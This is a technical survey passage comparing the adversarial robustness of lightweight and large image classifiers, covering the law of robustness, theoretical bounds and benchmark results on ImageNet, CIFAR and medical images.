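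If a single function with Lipschitz constant *L* is chosen before anyone sees the data, isoperimetry implies that its outputs typically vary by only about *L*/√*d*. When the outputs are this close to constant, positive and negative noise almost cancel out, and the probability of a correlation of size *a* with the noise is at most about exp(−*Ca*²*nd*/*L*²).

Training searches through many functions, so the proof must show that none of them is likely to succeed by chance. Because the parameters are bounded, a grid of about exp(*p*) functions, ignoring logarithms, approximates every network in the family. The probability that any function in the grid succeeds is at most about exp(*p* − *Ca*²*nd*/*L*²). This is tiny unless *L*² is at least about *a*²*nd*/*p*, which gives the law.

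The limit on parameter size is essential for deeper networks, since Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer networks don't need the limit. A ReLU network with *m* hidden neurons that fits the noise has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(*n*/*m*), up to one logarithmic factor, whatever the size of its weights. Each neuron puts a crease in the function, and creases along different hyperplanes cannot cancel, so a function with a small Lipschitz constant has only shallow creases. The proof can therefore use a grid over the functions themselves instead of a grid over the weights.

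Shmalo's version also shows that parameter count isn't always the relevant quantity. For a convolutional network with one hidden layer, *m* is the number of filters times the number of positions where they apply, so sharing a filter across positions saves parameters without reducing *m*.

### ShuffleNet V2 and ResNet-152

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and at the usual resolution each one has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so *nd* is about 1.93 × 10¹¹. The square root of *nd*/*p* is then

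- √(1.93 × 10¹¹ / 2.28 million) ≈ 291 for ShuffleNet V2, and
- √(1.93 × 10¹¹ / 60.2 million) ≈ 57 for ResNet-152.

The minimum for ShuffleNet V2 is about five times as high. The ratio is √(60.2/2.28) ≈ 5.1, because the size and resolution of the dataset cancel out.

The two figures mean little on their own, because they leave out the constants. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives an explicit version in which the bound is

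(*a*/512) · √(*nd*/(*cQ*)), with *Q* = *p* log(48*WJ*/*a*) + log(16/δ).

*W* is the range of the parameters, *J* is the rate at which the output changes with them, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With *c* = 1, dividing by 512 alone lowers the minimum to 0.57 for ShuffleNet V2 and 0.11 for ResNet-152, and the logarithm lowers both further. The logarithm would lower ResNet-152's minimum more and widen the gap, because *J* tends to be larger in deeper networks.

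A lower bound doesn't show how close either network comes to it. Lipschitz constants of 1,000 for ShuffleNet V2 and 5,000 for ResNet-152 would satisfy both bounds, even with the bounds' constant factors left out, and the larger network would be less smooth. More parameters make a smoother fit possible, but training may not produce one. Shmalo constructs a two-layer network with 2*n* neurons and a bounded Lipschitz constant that fits well-separated, high-dimensional data. But Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model stays fragile however many parameters it has.

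Both networks are also far smaller than the law requires for a smooth fit. Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, reports Bubeck and Sellke's prediction that a robust ImageNet classifier needs on the order of 10 billion parameters. ResNet-152 has about 0.6% of that. Borji also notes that the law measures perturbations by the ℓ2 norm, whereas most attacks in experiments are bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. In addition, the Lipschitz constant is a worst case over all possible inputs, so a steep region far from any photograph raises it without helping an attacker.

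### When the network does not fit the noise

The law applies only if the training error falls below the noise level, σ². A network that gives the same answer to every image has a Lipschitz constant of zero and needs hardly any parameters. A network that learned the true pattern exactly would have a training error of about σ², and its Lipschitz constant would only need to match the pattern's. A small network can therefore be smooth if it doesn't fit the noise.

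Size alone does not guarantee this. Wu, Huang and Zhang also proved that fitting below the noise level takes at least about *na*² parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. ShuffleNet V2 has 1.8 parameters per ImageNet training image, so under their result it could still fit the noise.

The fivefold ratio also assumes that both networks overfit by the same amount, because the minimum is proportional to *a*. If ResNet-152's training error were 0.5 below the noise level and ShuffleNet V2's were 0.1 below it, their minimums would be almost equal.

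### Extensions of the law

Wu, Huang and Zhang later dropped the isoperimetry assumption and still obtained a minimum, though a weaker one, of about √(*n*/*p*) for any bounded data. The ratio between the two networks is still five. They also proved a minimum proportional to *n*^(1/*d*), which does not depend on *p*. For ImageNet, *n*^(1/*d*) is about 1.0001, so this bound is of little use.

Peter extended the law to data with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. The original rate still holds if *Q* is at most 61*n*. ResNet-152 has 47 parameters per ImageNet image and the logarithm in *Q* is at least 3.9, so *Q* is at least 180*n*, which is above this limit. The guaranteed minimum for such a large network is therefore even lower, by a factor of about √(*n*/*Q*).

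The original theorem covers squared error and a single output, whereas image classifiers choose among classes. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives a version for classifiers, in which low training error and stable, confident predictions together require on the order of *nd* parameters. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended the original theorem to common classification losses.

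Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) extend the theory further, to networks with many weights fixed at zero. Peter explains that such a network's effective parameter count includes the information that its pattern of zeros carries about the data. ShuffleNet's designers fixed its groups before training, so its zeros should add nothing to the count. Pruning can add to the count if it uses the data to choose which weights to delete.

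### Models in which more parameters or a closer fit hurt

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, derived an exact formula for the error under attack in a simplified two-layer network. The first layer has fixed random weights, and adversarial training sets only the *N* weights of the second. The inputs are Gaussian, the targets are a linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance τ², and the attacker's perturbations are limited in ℓ2 norm. The formula holds in the limit where *N*, the number of training samples *n* and the input dimension *d* grow in proportion, and simulations with *d* = 100 and *n* = 300 matched it closely.

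Without an attack, the largest models had the lowest error, but this changed under attack. With noiseless data, *n*/*d* = 3 and an attack budget of up to 0.5, the best model had more parameters than training examples, but enlarging it further raised the error. With a budget of 0.1 and at least 100 examples per input dimension, the error in one of the plotted cases rose with *N* over the whole range. For budgets of 1 or more, models of every size did worse than always predicting zero.

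The results for large budgets have little bearing on adversarial examples as usually defined. In this model, a perturbation of length 1 can shift the true answer by one standard deviation, so the attacker changes the correct answer as well as the prediction. This objection applies less to the result for a budget of 0.1.

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, studied linear models with Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, and allowed only perturbations that leave the true answer unchanged. They split the model's error into *A*, the squared error along the true weight vector, and *B*, the squared length of the part at right angles to it. In the regression case, the error under an ℓ2 attack with budget ε is

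*A* + (1 + ε²)*B* + √((8ε²/π) · *B*(*A* + *B*)).

The attack magnifies only *B*, so reducing *B* can lower the error under attack even if *A* rises. Suppose there are twice as many inputs as training examples and the true weight vector has length 1. The smallest weights that fit the data exactly give *A* = *B* = 0.25, for an error of 0.50 without an attack and 0.77 under an attack with ε = 0.4. Shrinking every weight by a fifth raises *A* to 0.36 and lowers *B* to 0.16. The error without an attack rises to 0.52, but the error under attack falls to 0.73.

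Donhauser and colleagues proved that ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights, can produce this kind of gain. They obtained a similar result for adversarially trained linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks, where only one input determined the class. However, shrinking the weights leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the harm comes from fitting too closely. A linear model also has one weight per input, so enlarging it requires changing the data.

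Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved more generally that every method whose predictions stay close to all the training labels is vulnerable to adversarial examples, whatever the model's size. They assumed noisy labels, a smooth true pattern and inputs spread fairly evenly over a cube. An attacker can move a new input onto a nearby training point where the model has fitted the noise. More training data can make the problem worse, because the attacker can then reach more noisy points.

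In one of their simulations, with 80 training points and a single input, a smoothing method that did not fit the noise had a median error of 0.072 without an attack and 0.158 under an attack with a budget of 0.05. For a method that fitted every label exactly, the median error rose from 0.093 to 0.827. The theory is less informative for images because its critical budget is on the order of *n*^(−1/*d*), which for ImageNet is about 0.9999, or almost the full pixel range, and its constants depend on *d*.

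### Width, depth and the Lipschitz constant

Another argument against large networks is that each layer can magnify a perturbation, so wider and deeper networks should magnify it more. Huang, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, support this with a theorem about networks with independent Gaussian weights and activations that do not magnify changes. The expected Lipschitz constant is at most the product, over all layers, of

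(√*h*ⱼ₋₁ + √*h*ⱼ) · σⱼ,

where *h*ⱼ is the width of layer *j* and σⱼ is the standard deviation of its weights. For a fixed σⱼ, this bound grows with width and exponentially with depth. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) derives a similar bound, whose exponential growth requires weights above a certain size.

But standard practice does not keep σⱼ fixed, because He initialisation gives wider layers smaller starting weights. If all layers are equally wide, each contributes about 2.8 whatever the width, as in the earlier comparison of grouped and dense convolutions.

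The bound still grows almost threefold with every added layer, but it greatly overestimates the effect of depth. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) proved upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant. For fully connected networks with a variant of He initialisation and no biases, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is proportional to √(*d* · ln(*eD*)), where *D* is the number of hidden layers. It does not depend on width, and going from 50 hidden layers to 152 raises it by only about 11%. The theorem requires a width of at least about *d* times the sixth power of the depth, which is far wider than real classifiers.

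These theorems concern networks before training, and training can reverse the trend. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) describes an experiment with five fully connected networks of different depths on a small dataset. After training, estimates of the Lipschitz constant rose faster than linearly with depth, but at initialisation the lower estimates showed no such trend.

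Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, tried to reconcile the opposing theories for fully connected ReLU networks whose weights barely move during training. With He initialisation, *m* neurons per layer, *D* layers and *o* outputs, their upper bound on sensitivity is proportional to

√(*D*³*m*/*d*) · exp(−*m*/*D*³) + √(*o*/*d*).

The bound rises with network width *m* until *m* = *D*³/2, where *D* is the depth, then falls and levels off. For ten layers, the peak is at 500 neurons per layer. Greater depth raises the bound under He initialisation but lowers it under LeCun initialisation, which uses smaller weights. However, Zhu and colleagues averaged over random perturbations, so their result concerns sensitivity to noise, not to an attacker who picks the worst direction.

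### Where the theories conflict

| Result | Does the model fit the noise? | Quantity | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | Yes, by assumption | Lowest possible Lipschitz constant | More parameters lower it |
| Hassani and Javanmard | Not necessarily | Error under attack on new data | More parameters often raise it |
| Donhauser and colleagues | No noise in the main result | Error under attack on new data | None tested separately from the data; exact fitting raises it |
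| Peng and Yang | Yes, closely | Error under attack on new data | No size avoids the added error |
| Huang and colleagues | Untrained | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Width and depth raise it if the weight scale is fixed |
| Dirksen and colleagues | Untrained | Lipschitz constant | Width has no effect; depth raises it slightly |

The law of robustness is compatible with the results on error under attack. Hassani and Javanmard note that a small model may have a low Lipschitz constant if it does not fit the training data perfectly, a case the law does not cover. The law is also compatible with Peng and Yang's theorem. Enough parameters make a smooth fit possible, but a function that smoothly fits a wrong label is still wrong at that point.

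Huang and colleagues infer from their upper bound that wider networks are less robust, but Dirksen and colleagues' result shows that this inference fails for very wide networks with the usual weight scale. For adversarially trained networks, the law suggests that more capacity should help if the network fits noisy labels, while the random-features model suggests that it can hurt. Neither theorem covers a convolutional network with all its layers trained, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Madry and colleagues' experiments favour more capacity, and Huang and colleagues' experiments favour it mainly in the earlier layers.

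The best theoretical argument for lightweight networks is that they may fit less of the noise. But regularisation or early stopping can give a large network the same advantage while keeping the capacity that a smooth fit requires.

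## Attacks on networks given standard training on ImageNet and CIFAR

On ImageNet, undefended lightweight networks are usually easier to fool than larger ones. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the results are mixed, and lightweight networks do better under some attacks. Size may not explain either result, because the networks also differ in design, accuracy on clean images and, often, training.

### The first large comparison

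Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ready-made ImageNet classifiers from seven families. They picked 1,000 images at random and, for each network, discarded the ones it misclassified. They searched for the smallest change that made the network predict a particular wrong class. Iterative FGSM succeeded on nearly every image for every network, so Su and colleagues compared the networks by the size of the change instead of the success rate.

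AlexNet, with about 60 million parameters, was the most robust. A MobileNet with about 1.5 million parameters was more vulnerable by every measure. Accuracy can hardly explain the gap, because the two networks have similar clean accuracies (56.9% for AlexNet and 59.1% for the MobileNet). This MobileNet also takes 160-pixel images, which are smaller than AlexNet's and should have made it harder to attack under the √*d* law of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

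Su and colleagues also reported a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They took the six networks with the best combinations of the two and fitted a line to them:

smallest ℓ∞ change ≈ 0.029 · ln(1 − clean accuracy) + 0.062.

The formula gives a change of 0.038 at AlexNet's accuracy and 0.011 at the 82.7% accuracy of NASNet, the most accurate network. It describes only the best networks at each level of accuracy. For example, it gives 0.036 at the MobileNet's accuracy, but the MobileNet was among the most vulnerable of the 18 networks.

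Networks of different sizes within the same family were similarly robust, and Su and colleagues concluded that design matters more than size. Fooling deeper versions of ResNet, DenseNet and Inception required slightly larger ℓ∞ changes than fooling shallower ones.

One of their results shows that an attack setting can easily make a small network look more robust than it is. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small ℓ2 change, lets the attacker require the wrong class to outscore all the others by a minimum gap. With the gap set to 40, the attack almost never succeeded on the small MobileNet, but with no gap required, it succeeded nearly every time on almost all the networks. Su and colleagues explain that networks produce scores on different scales, so a fixed gap is harder to reach on some than on others.

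### Newer networks and training recipes

Later work overturned the idea that accurate networks must be fragile. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 public ImageNet models and found that clean accuracy and adversarial robustness rise together, as do parameter count and adversarial robustness. Their robustness score is the accuracy under attack, averaged over FGSM and PGD with a geometric mean, divided by the clean accuracy. A score of 1 would mean that the attacks had no effect. These are some of the scores:

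| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 1 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| ShuffleNet V2, standard width | 2 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| ShuffleNet V2, double width | 7 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 2 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| MobileNet V2 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| AlexNet | 61 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| VGG-19 | 144 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50, older recipe | 26 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
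| ResNet-50, A1 recipe | 26 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

SqueezeNet kept only 1% of its clean accuracy under attack, and AlexNet only 4%. The last two rows differ far more, although they are for the same network. The A1 recipe trains for 600 passes through the data and uses stronger data augmentation, a modern optimiser and a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It includes no adversarial examples. Across 19 designs, it raised the average score from 0.12 to 0.47.

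A score of 0.55 is suspiciously high for an undefended network, and gradient masking could explain part of it. Hesse and colleagues reached very similar conclusions when they checked their measure against AutoAttack, so masking is less likely to be a general explanation, but it could still have affected this network's score. Even so, changing the training recipe altered ResNet-50's measured robustness far more than switching between a small and a large network did under the older recipe.

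The same list of models allows a cleaner comparison of sizes, because Hesse and colleagues scored five ResNets that were all trained with A3, a shorter version of the recipe that takes 100 passes through the training data. The scores rose with size, from 0.17 for ResNet-18 through 0.27, 0.34 and 0.39 to 0.40 for ResNet-152. Clean accuracy also rose, from 0.68 to 0.81. EfficientNet-B0, a compact network with 5 million parameters, scored 0.17 with the same recipe, the same as ResNet-18, which is more than twice its size.

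The trend within a family can be misleading when its networks don't share a training recipe. From narrowest to widest, the four versions of ShuffleNet V2 scored 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.05, but the higher scores of the two wider versions may come from their training rather than their size. Their calibration error (the mismatch between a network's confidence and how often it is right) is about five times that of the two narrower ones, which suggests a different training recipe. In MnasNet, another lightweight family, higher scores also coincide with high calibration error, though they don't rise steadily with width. From narrowest to widest, its versions scored 0.02, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.13, and the second and fourth have the high calibration error.

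### Growing a network within its family

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) dealt with this problem in *Robust ART* by training 49 designs themselves. All the convolutional networks had the same optimiser (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD), the same data augmentation and 100 passes through ImageNet. The researchers then ran nine kinds of attack and measured the share of correctly classified images that each network still classified correctly. They ran most of the attacks at three budgets, which for ℓ∞ attacks were 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255.

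Larger networks were more robust in most families, including ResNet, but not consistently in ShuffleNet V2, MobileNet V2 or MobileNetV3. In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues drew 200 networks of various sizes from each of three supernets, which are large networks trained so that many smaller networks inside them can work on their own. Larger networks were more robust in the two supernets based on ResNet, but not in the one based on MobileNetV3.

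This does not support the claim that small networks are more robust. Suppose that three sizes of ShuffleNet each keep 10% of their correct answers under attack, and three sizes of ResNet keep 15%, 20% and 25%. Enlarging the ShuffleNet doesn't help, yet every ShuffleNet is less robust than every ResNet. The trend within a family shows only how much added capacity helps, so judging whether the lightweight design is more robust requires comparing families. No lightweight convolutional network was among the five most robust designs in the worst case over all the attacks. Four of those five were transformers, which use attention layers instead of convolutions, and the fifth was an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither.

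Design also affected robustness among networks of similar size. WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3 have almost the same number of parameters and the same clean accuracy, and were trained the same way. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.5/255, WideResNet still correctly classified 36.6% of the images it had classified correctly without the attack, compared with 23.7% for RepVGG.

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, in *On Adversarial Robustness*, also measured the return on capacity, using PGD with ten steps and a budget of 8/255. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. In four of five ImageNet families, accuracy under attack rose with every increase in parameters:

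| Family | Parameters (millions) | Top-five accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNAS, MobileNet-style | 4.8 to 6.5 | 1.8% to 3.0% |
| DenseNAS, ResNet-style | 11.1 to 24.7 | 2.0% to 4.3% |
| ResNet | 11.7 to 25.6 | 2.4% to 4.7% |
| DenseNet | 8.0 to 14.2 | 6.9% to 10.5% |

In the fifth family, EfficientNet, accuracy under attack peaked at 17.0% with 19 million parameters and fell in larger networks. The smallest EfficientNet, with 5.3 million parameters, still scored 8.1%, higher than a ResNet-50 almost five times its size. Small networks can therefore be more robust than larger ones from another family, even where adding capacity helps within each family. The MobileNet-style DenseNAS networks were about as small as the smallest EfficientNet but did much worse, so the advantage does not come from a low parameter count.

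### A recipe that suits one network and not another

Using the same training recipe for every network does not guarantee a fair test, because the recipe may suit some designs better than others. The clearest example is the wide version of MobileNetV3 (1.4 times the standard width), which Tang and colleagues trained twice, first with SGD, as for all their convolutional networks, and then with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

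| MobileNetV3, 1.4 times standard width | SGD | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Correct answers that survive PGD | 11.4% | 21.6% |
| Score on naturally corrupted images | 30.2 | 36.5 |

The network's size, structure and training images stayed the same, but its measured robustness almost doubled. As a share of all test images, accuracy under PGD rose from about 8% (0.692 × 0.114) to about 16%. The rise in clean accuracy suggests that SGD had trained the network poorly.

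AdamW also helped ShuffleNet V2, but in most cases it made ResNet-50 and a RegNet, another large convolutional network, less robust. Using SGD throughout a comparison therefore favours the large networks, while using AdamW throughout favours the small ones. Tang and colleagues recommend AdamW for lightweight networks and the same training for all networks in a comparison, but these recommendations conflict when comparing a ShuffleNet with a ResNet. A researcher could instead tune the training recipe for each network separately and compare the best results.

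The flat trend within the lightweight families may also depend on the optimiser. Tang and colleagues measured that trend on networks trained with SGD. If SGD lowers robustness more in the wider versions than in the narrow ones, it could hide a benefit of capacity.

### Query attacks on ImageNet

The attacks so far used the networks' gradients. *From Attack to Defense* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) used attacks that only query the network. SimBA tries small changes and keeps those that lower the network's confidence in the correct class. HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack use only the predicted class. They start from a heavily altered image that the network misclassifies and move it closer to the original while keeping the prediction wrong.

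The attacks targeted eight pretrained networks, using 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, that every network classified correctly. The table gives the average amount of noise in the successful attacks, with the spread after the ± sign. A network that takes more noise to fool is more robust.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | SimBA | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet V2 | 2.3 | 0.021 ± 0.031 | 0.015 ± 0.029 | 0.017 ± 0.033 |
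| MobileNet V2 | 3.5 | 0.029 ± 0.036 | 0.028 ± 0.038 | 0.031 ± 0.044 |
| GoogLeNet | 6.6 | 0.045 ± 0.044 | 0.081 ± 0.088 | 0.088 ± 0.093 |
| DenseNet | 14.1 | 0.036 ± 0.040 | 0.081 ± 0.077 | 0.091 ± 0.086 |
| Xception | 22.9 | 0.050 ± 0.048 | 0.083 ± 0.080 | 0.088 ± 0.091 |
| Inception V3 | 27.2 | 0.038 ± 0.046 | 0.058 ± 0.071 | 0.071 ± 0.091 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 0.039 ± 0.043 | 0.055 ± 0.061 | 0.062 ± 0.069 |
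| VGG-19 | 143.7 | 0.035 ± 0.041 | 0.024 ± 0.036 | 0.027 ± 0.039 |

(The parameter count for DenseNet belongs to the 169-layer version. The paper names the 161-layer version beside the noise figures.)

ShuffleNet V2 took the least noise to fool under all three attacks. But robustness did not rise steadily with size. The largest network, VGG-19, was the second least robust under two of the attacks, just behind MobileNet V2. GoogLeNet did about as well as networks several times its size, and the most robust networks were mid-sized. Depthwise convolution does not explain the order either, since Xception uses it as heavily as MobileNet V2 does but took about three times as much noise to fool under HopSkipJump.

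The spreads are often at least as large as the averages, so many individual images do not follow the ranking. If the spreads are standard deviations across the 1,000 images, the averages are fairly precise. For HopSkipJump, the uncertainty would be about 0.001 for ShuffleNet V2 and 0.003 for Xception, far less than the 0.068 gap between their averages.

The noise measure is harder to interpret. Juraev and colleagues defined noise as 1 − SSIM, where SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images:

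SSIM(*x*, *y*) = (2μₓμᵧ + *c*₁)(2σₓᵧ + *c*₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + *c*₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + *c*₂)).

Here μ is the average pixel value, σ² is the variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two images, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are small constants. Suppose an attacker adds random noise to a patch of the image without changing its average brightness. Ignoring the constants, 1 − SSIM is then *n*/(2σₓ² + *n*), where *n* is the variance of the noise. This is about 0.05 in a textured patch with ten times the variance of the noise, and 0.33 in a smoother patch with the same variance as the noise. The value is about seven times as large in the smoother patch, even though the two changes have the same ℓ2 size. No one can therefore convert these results into a perturbation budget, and the ranking could differ if the researchers had measured the changes with a norm.

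HopSkipJump also ran for at most 20 steps, and the Boundary Attack for at most 1,000. Both attacks reduce the noise as they proceed, so if they progress slowly on a network, it will look more robust than it is.

### The reversal on CIFAR

On the two CIFAR datasets, Juraev and colleagues found that HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack needed more noise to fool the lightweight networks than the medium and heavy ones. This is the most favourable result for lightweight networks among these comparisons. The test was fairer than the one on ImageNet in one respect, because the researchers trained all the CIFAR networks from scratch with the same number of passes, batch size and learning rate. They again used only images that every network classified correctly.

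Under SimBA, however, the medium-sized networks remained the most robust. If all three attacks had found close to the smallest change that fools each network, their robustness rankings would probably have been more similar. At least one attack therefore likely made much larger changes than necessary on some networks, but the experiment does not show which attack.

The image size, number of classes, number of training images and source of the weights all differed between ImageNet and CIFAR, and any of these differences could have caused the reversal. Low clean accuracy may also have contributed. On CIFAR-100, ShuffleNet V2 had a clean accuracy of 64.2%, while the other networks ranged from 69.4% to 79.1%. But MobileNet V2 reached 94.2% on CIFAR-10, about the same as ResNet-152, so low accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

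*On Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, from the University of Waterloo, also found a lightweight network doing well on CIFAR-10. Ben Daya, Shafiee and colleagues trained SqueezeNet and five other designs and attacked them on 1,000 images that all six classified correctly. SqueezeNet, with 0.7 million parameters, and Network in Network, with 6.6 million, were the two most robust designs under both FGSM and its iterated version. The least robust was LeNet-5, the smallest of the six, with only 0.09 million parameters.

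SqueezeNet's advantage disappeared under the one-pixel attack, which changes a single pixel by any amount and uses the network's output probabilities instead of its gradients. This attack fooled SqueezeNet on about 48% of the images, the highest rate for any network, and one version of LeNet-5 on 20%. The two attacks exploit different weaknesses, since FGSM changes every pixel slightly, so robustness to FGSM need not carry over to the one-pixel attack.

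The larger networks in this study were also poorly trained. Its two versions of VGG-16 had clean accuracies of 65.8% and 70.1% on CIFAR-10, whereas Juraev and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to 93.3%. SqueezeNet's 80.4% was one of the best results in the study, so its robustness may reflect better training. Ben Daya and colleagues concluded that neither parameter count nor computation predicts robustness. Accuracy did not predict robustness across designs either. One version of AlexNet and one of LeNet-5 both had a clean accuracy of about 79%, but the weakest iterated attack fooled the AlexNet on 20.6% of the images and the LeNet-5 on 77.2%. Within a single design, the more accurate versions were usually more robust.

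A stronger attack can also reverse an apparent advantage. Besides their ImageNet tests, Devaguptapu and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks designed by a computer search. Three of these, with 3.4 to 3.6 million parameters, are much smaller than a standard ResNet-50.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 97.0% | 58.5% | 7.1% |
| P-DARTS | 97.1% | 58.7% | 9.3% |
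| PC-DARTS | 97.1% | 60.6% | 9.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 52.4% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 50.1% | 23.5% |

The small networks found by architecture search had less than half the ResNets' accuracy under PGD, although they would seem more robust than the ResNets if tested only with FGSM at the same budget of 8/255. Their small size did not cause this gap, because when Devaguptapu and colleagues combined several small networks made from randomly chosen parts of the same kind, the combination reached 21.7% accuracy under PGD with only 2.7 million parameters.

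### Three versions of MobileNet

Comparing networks within one lightweight family reduces the design differences between them, but several remain. In *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) attacked three ready-made MobileNets with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The attacks' average success rates were 97.6% against MobileNet V2, 92.3% against MobileNetV3-Small and 91.1% against MobileNetV3-Large.

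The attacks fooled MobileNetV3-Large (5.5 million parameters) least often, followed by MobileNetV3-Small (2.5 million) and then MobileNetV2 (3.5 million), so robustness did not consistently rise or fall with size. MobileNetV3-Small was more robust than MobileNetV2 despite being less accurate. Juraev and colleagues credit MobileNetV3's blocks that amplify some channels and suppress others, and its activation function, which is smoother than ReLU. They did not test these features separately, and the difference could also come from how the pretrained weights were trained.

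All three MobileNets were far less robust than the large Inception networks in the same study. The attacks' average success rate was 73.3% on Inception V3 (27.2 million parameters), 48.6% on Inception V4 (42.7 million) and 40.2% on Inception-ResNet V2 (55.8 million).

### What these comparisons cannot separate

The studies above control for different things:

| Study | Training recipe | Treatment of clean accuracy |
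|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Ready-made networks | Excludes each network's errors, with a check on shared images |
| Hesse and colleagues | Mostly ready-made, with some shared recipes | Divides by clean accuracy |
| Tang and colleagues | Shared by all convolutional networks | Excludes each network's errors |
| Juraev and colleagues, ImageNet | Ready-made networks | Uses images that all networks classify correctly |
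| Juraev and colleagues, CIFAR | Shared | Uses images that all networks classify correctly |
| Ben Daya and colleagues | Own training, with uneven results | Uses images that all networks classify correctly |
| Devaguptapu and colleagues | Chosen to match each design's published accuracy | Counts all test images |

Testing only on images that every network classifies correctly stops a network from benefiting from low clean accuracy, but it leaves out the hard images. Of the 1,000 images that Su and colleagues drew, only 327 were classified correctly by all 18 networks. The trends on those 327 were consistent with the main results.

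In some families, such as EfficientNet, larger networks take larger images. The smallest EfficientNet takes images 224 pixels a side, and the next two take 240 and 260. Tang and colleagues found that larger EfficientNets were less robust to ℓ∞ attacks and suspected that the larger images were the cause. When they varied image size separately in their supernets, larger images did make networks less robust. Devaguptapu and colleagues kept all the EfficientNets at 224 pixels and found that robustness rose with network size up to about 19 million parameters, then fell. The largest versions were designed for much bigger images, which may explain the fall, and their clean accuracy dropped as well.

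Even at the same nominal budget, an attack may change one network's images more than another's. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tested FGSM on ResNet-50 and MobileNet V2, using 500 images that both classified correctly. The attack fooled ResNet-50 more often at the smallest budget (94.2% against 90.8%) and MobileNet V2 more often at the next (98.8% against 97.6%), though the margins of error overlap in both cases. The study's image-quality figures imply that, at the largest budget, the changes to ResNet-50's images were about twice as large as those to MobileNet V2's, probably because the networks scale their inputs differently.

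Success rates this close to 100% make it almost impossible to rank the networks, and attacks at ordinary budgets do about as well against every undefended network. ViT-B/16, a transformer, was the fourth most robust of the 49 designs that Tang and colleagues trained. In the worst case over all the attacks, it kept 22.3% of its correct answers at the smallest budgets, which for ℓ∞ attacks meant 0.5/255. At the middle budgets, with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, it kept 0.06%, or about 21 of some 33,000 images, and at the largest it kept none. The usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255, so differences between undefended networks, in either direction, appear mainly under attacks with smaller budgets than usual.

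## Tests on medical images, handwriting and street scenes

The strongest published evidence that smaller networks are more robust comes from medical images. On chest X-rays, a five-layer network kept 88% accuracy under an attack that left ResNet-50 with less than 1%. But the five-layer network has about 8.5 million parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as the smallest network it beat, so a low parameter count can't explain its robustness. Studies of handwriting and street scenes don't show a general advantage for lightweight networks either.

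### The medical experiment

In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (2022), Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues compared CBR-LargeT, a plain stack of five convolutions, with ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers. They used three diagnostic tasks: classifying chest X-rays (pneumonia or normal), photographs of skin lesions (melanoma or not) and cross-sectional scans of the retina (three diseases or normal). They trained each network from random weights ten times per task, with a different split of the images each time.

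The table gives accuracy under white-box PGD. For each task, it uses the budget with the widest gap between the most and least robust networks. The budgets make sense only as colour levels out of 255, so ε = 1 means 1/255.

| Network | X-rays, no attack | X-rays, ε = 1 | Skin, ε = 0.1 | Retina, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 96.43% | 88.37% | 92.63% | 78.35% |
| ResNet-8 | 97.43% | 15.07% | 53.30% | 55.85% |
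| ResNet-20 | 97.46% | 7.10% | 38.17% | 35.23% |
| ResNet-32 | 97.41% | 0.43% | 41.83% | 37.98% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.90% | 0.83% | 43.63% | 36.13% |

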